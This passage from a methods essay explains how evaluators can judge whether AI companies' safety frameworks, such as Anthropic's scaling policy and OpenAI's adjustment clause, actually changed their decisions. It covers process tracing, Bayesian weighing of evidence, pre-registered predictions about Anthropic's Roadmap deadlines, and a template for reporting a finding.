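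An evaluator should count a commitment as preserved only if the new document covers the same conduct, binds the company at least as firmly, and is as easy for outsiders to check. The security audits that Zhu traced to the compliance framework may meet this standard. The commitment to pause does not appear to have been carried over to that framework. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Its earlier versions are offline, so changes to it are also hard to check.

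Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect and about two months before version 3.0. Gallagher thinks Anthropic deliberately made only its vague promises legally binding and left the detailed ones without legal force. This also made it less risky for Anthropic to keep the pause commitment in January and drop it in February, because the compliance framework did not contain it.

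Anthropic may separate its legal commitments from its scaling policy for ordinary reasons. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in its own way, and Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate documents to keep its scaling policy focused. Lawyers at any company would also advise against putting ambitious promises in a document if breaking them could lead to fines. The separation is therefore weak evidence of retreat at Anthropic, but it suggests that the law gives every company a reason to promise less in enforceable documents.

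### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI dealt with the same competitive problem in April 2025 by keeping its requirements but adding a clause that lets it adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

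The timing is again consistent with both learning and retreat. OpenAI made the requirements adjustable three months before it first treated a model as High for biology, so they were close to applying. The company announced the clause in its changelog, and the reason for it dates back at least to METR's 2023 proposal. OpenAI's clause requires an actual release by a rival, whereas Anthropic's old exception could apply when a rival was merely on track to cross a threshold.

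OpenAI's clause is easier to test than Anthropic's rewrite because OpenAI's safeguards remain requirements until it says otherwise. OpenAI would break its own framework if it lowered a safeguard in response to a rival without acknowledging the change. Anthropic has a looser counterpart for cases where it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals are dangerous too, it must compare itself with them in a Risk Report. Its board and trustees must approve the report if that argument plays a major part in the decision.

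Both arrangements depend on the company's opinion of its competitors. Williams and Freund warn that an escape clause gives a company a reason to argue that its own model adds little to the danger, even when that is untrue. An evaluator could check what the company knew about the rival's safeguards when it lowered its own, and whether its plan to lower them predated the rival's release.

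## Combining the results, checking them and fixing predictions in advance

By this stage an evaluator may have a pattern across several companies, a tested link in one decision and a graded list of causes. Of the three methods that produced these results, context-mechanism-outcome configurations help the evaluator decide where to look, process tracing tests one link at a time, and contribution analysis combines the results into an argument.

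The "early warning" configuration, for example, predicts that staff will build a safeguard in advance if test scores have been rising toward a threshold. An evaluator could pick a launch that followed months of rising scores, then use process tracing to check whether engineers started the safeguard because the policy would require it. In the contribution analysis, the evaluator weighs the policy's influence alongside the company's other reasons for building the safeguard. If the policy did not influence the engineers' decision, the configuration needs revising.

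### A combined procedure and a real campaign

Befani and Mayne set out a procedure for joining process tracing to contribution analysis. It begins once the evaluator has a draft contribution story and knows its weak points, and it has three parts:

1. Test the intervention. See whether it passes its hoop tests, and if it does, look for a smoking gun.
2. Test every other possible cause in the same way, one at a time.
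3. Combine the causes that survive into a single account, and test that account against all the alternatives.

The evaluator runs the hoop tests on every cause before looking for a smoking gun for any of them. This saves a lot of work, because a single document can sometimes rule out a cause that would have taken months to confirm. For Anthropic's November training delay, the evaluator could first check whether managers had consulted the policy when they set the new standard, whether they believed OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, and whether the computers were free in November. The evaluator would then search through months of messages only for the causes that passed.

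More than one cause can pass the first two parts. The third part is stricter, because evidence that confirms the complete account also rules out the others. Befani and Mayne would attempt the third part only with good evidence on every relevant cause. Outsiders studying an AI company will rarely have such evidence, so most should stop after the second part.

Befani and Mayne demonstrated the procedure on their invented teacher-training program and called it a proof of concept. In 2017 Befani and another evaluator, Gavin Stedman-Bryce, published an evaluation of a real campaign for universal health care in Ghana, using a method they called contribution tracing. According to BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, the method adds explicit criteria for collecting data and measuring confidence in the findings, which should reduce confirmation bias and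 make the reasoning easier to inspect. A campaign is more like a safety framework than teacher training is, since campaigners usually try to change what a few officials decide.

In *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, Befani (2021) recalls that Stedman-Bryce let her rework an earlier evaluation to see how it would look with Bayes' rule. If that evaluation was the Ghana study, the rework showed how to weigh evidence the evaluators already had, but it could not show how much better their evidence would have been if they had set the criteria first.

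Befani's guide draws on six applications, in areas such as forestry, energy and public health. She learned from one colleague's attempt that seeking information people normally keep confidential can be risky, a problem evaluators of AI companies will face constantly. She advises taking time to build trust with the people who hold the documents.

### When the methods disagree

Averaging the methods' answers is a mistake, because they may be answers to different questions. A comparison of twenty launches could show that companies with strict thresholds delay no more often than others, while a trace of one launch shows that a threshold delayed it. Both findings could be right if thresholds seldom delay launches but did delay that one. The evaluator would then look for what was unusual about that launch and add it to the configuration as a context to test elsewhere.

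Other conflicts are real. The "convenient reading" configuration fits OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, but an early message showing that staff had always read the rule that way should count for more in explaining that launch, because it is direct evidence of how they reasoned. The configuration might still hold for other companies.

Agreement between methods can also be misleading. If an evaluator drafts a configuration from a company's press statement and then cites the same statement when tracing the decision, both methods are relying on the same piece of evidence.

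### Two easy mistakes with the numbers

The result of a Bayesian calculation depends heavily on the starting probability. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the framework delayed a launch as if it didn't. An evaluator who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.91. One who starts at 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or a probability of 0.71. To get from 0.2 to 0.91, the evidence would have to be forty times as likely.

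A low starting probability is often reasonable, since many commitments describe what a company already does. It makes sense to calculate the result from at least two starting points and report them all. The earlier estimate started from even odds and ended with a 64–78% probability that Anthropic would not have had safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4 without its policy. Starting at 20%, the same evidence raises the probability to 31–47%, so someone who started there should still think the policy probably wasn't needed.

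The other mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If a company's statement is three times as likely when its framework mattered as when it didn't, the statement raises the probability that the framework mattered from 0.5 to 0.75. If a newspaper then quotes the statement and the evaluator enters the article as a second item with the same ratio, the probability rises to 0.90, even though the article adds no new evidence.

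To avoid this, the evaluator should ask how much more likely the second item is if the claim is true than if it is false, *given that the first already exists*. A newspaper would quote the statement whether or not it was true, so the article's ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.75. Partial overlap is harder to judge. If two managers discussed the decision before their interviews, their accounts are not independent, but the second may still add something. With a ratio of 1.2 for the second account, the probability would rise to 0.78.

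### Whether explicit probabilities help

Evaluators disagree about whether to use numbers like these. Befani argues that theory-based evaluators usually develop a theory but never formally assess the strength of their evidence or how confident it should make them. Explicit probabilities let other people retrace and repeat the reasoning, and see exactly where they disagree, whether over the starting point, the strength of one piece of evidence or what a document means. Befani became more convinced of the need for a formula when she taught the method and found that people tended to confuse hoop tests with smoking guns.

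The main objection is that the numbers are guesses. Nobody has data on how often spokespeople credit a framework that played no part in a decision. Small errors also multiply. The first calculation for Opus 4 combined six ratios and gave 76%. If every ratio was too high by a factor of 1.3, an error nobody could detect, the correct answer would be 40%, or 94% if every ratio was too low by the same factor. The errors would probably not all be in the same direction, but an evaluator who wants the policy to have worked might well err in the same direction each time.

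Befani's compromise lets people choose a phrase, such as "highly confident" or "barely more confident than not", that corresponds to a range of probabilities. A specialist then does the calculation. She says the method costs little more than an ordinary case study, but it has a steep learning curve, few evaluators know it, and some who tried it gave up early.

Explicit numbers seem worth using for the few strongest pieces of evidence, as long as the evaluator publishes the inputs and reports a range. Applying them to every email would take a long time and make the result look more exact than it is. It is less clear whether they make evaluators more accurate. Training in this kind of reasoning can improve people's forecasts, but evaluators of past decisions, unlike forecasters, usually don't find out whether they were right.

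### Having other people check the finding

A second coder should read the same evidence and assign probabilities without seeing the first coder's. The two are unlikely to agree exactly, so comparing their conclusions is more useful. If both start from even odds, and one coder's likelihood ratios multiply to 4 and the other's to 1.5, they reach 80% and 60%. The report should give both figures and identify the item of evidence that accounts for most of the gap.

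Someone other than the evaluator should argue for the rival explanation. This reviewer needs the same access as the evaluator and should start before the evaluator drafts the findings. For Anthropic, the reviewer could start from Mowshowitz's view that the company is sometimes forced to act as it does, and look for whatever might have forced each decision. A known critic of the company would be a good choice, provided they are willing to admit when the rival explanation fails.

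The evaluator should also publish the coding sheet, with a row for each piece of evidence. Each row should give the date and source, both probabilities with the reasons for them, and any other evidence it overlaps with. Readers can then change a probability and recalculate the result. If a document is confidential, the evaluator can remove the text but leave the row and its probabilities, so that readers know how much of the conclusion depends on material they can't see.

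These checks don't make a few cases representative. Even if frameworks changed only 37% of decisions, an evaluator who picked three decisions at random would find about 5% of the time that a framework had changed all three. In practice the cases aren't picked at random, and many come from Anthropic because it publishes so much. An evaluator can take a mechanism found at Anthropic and test it at another company, but can't assume it will work equally often there.

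### Registering predictions before a decision

The safest way to avoid fitting a theory to a known outcome is to write down predictions first. The evaluator picks a decision with a date and states the competing explanations. The evaluator then lists the possible outcomes so that exactly one will occur, and gives each a probability under each explanation. The evaluator should also record who will judge which outcome happened, and when.

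A company that reads the predictions could try to produce evidence that makes it look good. If the evaluator announces that a memo citing the threshold will count in the framework's favor, managers have a reason to write one. One solution is to publish only a hash of the predictions before the decision and release the text afterward. Anyone could then check the text against the hash to confirm that the evaluator had not changed it.

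Embedded evaluators could help judge the outcomes. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a convenient source of decisions to predict because its goals have dates. Five of those goals were still open in early December 2026.

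| Due | Goal | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | Policy on embedded evaluators | Publish a proposal on how governments can support deeper access, including evaluators' funding, access and independence |
| January 1, 2027 | Automated attack investigations | Build a system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products |
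| January 1, 2027 | "Eyes on everything" | Aim to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or models |
| January 15, 2027 | Policy on the pace of AI development | Publish a proposal, or explain why it decided not to |
| July 1, 2027 | Better security throughout the company | Aim to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements |

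Outsiders can judge the two policy goals by reading what Anthropic publishes, but the others are harder to judge. Anthropic describes the third goal as "moving toward" a state of close monitoring, and almost any progress would fit that description, so an evaluator should ask the company before January 1 what share of its development work the records must cover.

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its old goals, helps with setting probabilities because it preserves the original wording and, for many goals, how confident the company was. That confidence has not reliably predicted results. Anthropic finished its automated attacker early despite having only moderate confidence in that goal. For its alignment assessments, it had moderate confidence in the parts that relied on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and high confidence in the rest, which included the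 testing that fell short.

An evaluator should also save copies of the Roadmap itself. Anthropic listed seven goals in June 2026, including one on alignment. After the October changes it listed five, none of which was a dated alignment goal.

### What two explanations predict

Suppose we want to know whether the Roadmap's dates affect what Anthropic does. One explanation is that staff treat the dates as real deadlines and would work differently without them. The other is that the dates make no difference, and Anthropic publishes policy proposals when it needs them for its wider legislative campaign.

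Anthropic would have reasons to publish a proposal on evaluators even without the Roadmap. It signed the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei's November essay also includes embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation.

Funding is the awkward part of that proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A detailed proposal might imply that Anthropic should end this arrangement. Staff could leave funding vague if they were writing for a campaign, but would have to cover it if they were working through the Roadmap's list.

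Much of the substance on the pace goal is already public. Amodei has proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before using new models with "significantly greater capabilities" for research, and Lifland quotes a provision that would let a government agency extend the wait substantially. The January document would go further if it defined "significantly greater capabilities", explained how to detect violations, or added another tool, such as the limits on computing power for AI research that Lifland's group prefers.

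The probabilities below are illustrative. The last column starts from even odds and gives the probability that the deadline matters if that outcome occurs.

| Outcome | If the deadline matters | If it makes no difference | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators, due December 15** | | | |
| A proposal on time that covers funding, access and independence | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A proposal on time that omits at least one of them | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
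| Nothing by the deadline | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| **Pace, due January 15** | | | |
| A proposal on time that goes beyond the November outline | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| A proposal on time that mostly repeats the outline | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| An explanation, on time, of why there is no proposal | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Nothing by the deadline | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Given these numbers, the best evidence that the deadline matters would be Anthropic explaining why it had *not* written a proposal. A company that wanted to influence Congress would publish a good proposal even without a deadline, but it would be unlikely to announce that it had no proposal unless it had promised to. Anthropic has made a similar announcement before. After its data retention study, it had until May 11 to set a new goal or say that it wouldn't, and on May 5 it said that it wouldn't.

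If Anthropic met both deadlines with the most thorough kind of document, multiplying the ratios would give 67%. That is probably too high, because the same people may write both documents, in which case the two results would not be fully independent. Meeting these deadlines would also demand little of Anthropic. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy has no gate a model must pass before deployment, and publishing a policy document on time would not address that objection.

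The training run that Anthropic postponed to January is a better test of costly restraint. If the decision to start depends on the company's new standard for alignment and security, someone should assess the company against that standard before the run begins, and a poor result should delay the start again. If the decision depends on the schedule, the run will start when the computers are ready, and any assessment may come afterwards. Outsiders probably won't learn when the assessment happens or when the run starts, but METR's embedded staff might. The evaluator would still have to find out whether the standard came from the scaling policy.

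### Reporting a finding in one paragraph

A short finding should include the alternative decision, the uncertainty and the missing evidence, since many readers will see nothing else. For Claude Opus 4, it might read:

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, when version 2.2 of its scaling policy was in force. The policy may have been necessary for the safeguards to be ready by then. Without it, managers might have launched the model first and added filters later. The probability that the policy was necessary is 64–78% if we start from even odds and 31–47% if we start from 20%. The best evidence is Holden Karnofsky's account of how the policy led researchers to prioritize the filters, but he helped design such policies. The strongest rival explanation is that leaders feared a biological attack and would have acted without the policy, and Anthropic's later restraint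 with Mythos slightly favors this explanation. No second coder has checked the probabilities. Messages from spring 2025 about launching without filters could change the conclusion, but no outsider is known to have looked for them. The finding does not extend to Anthropic's other decisions or to other companies.

The same paragraph works as a template, with the words in italics to be replaced:

> *Company* made *decision* on *date*, when *version* of its framework was in force. The framework *very probably / probably / possibly / probably did not* change this decision. Without the framework, the company would probably have made *alternative decision*. The probability that the framework changed the decision is *range* if we start from even odds and *range* if we start from *lower figure*. The best evidence is *item*, from *source*, who had *interest in the outcome*. The strongest rival explanation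 is *cause*, and *evidence* counts *for or against* it. *Number* people coded the evidence independently, and *name* argued for the rival explanation. The evaluator could not see *records*, and *specific evidence* would change the conclusion. The finding does not extend to *other decisions or companies*.
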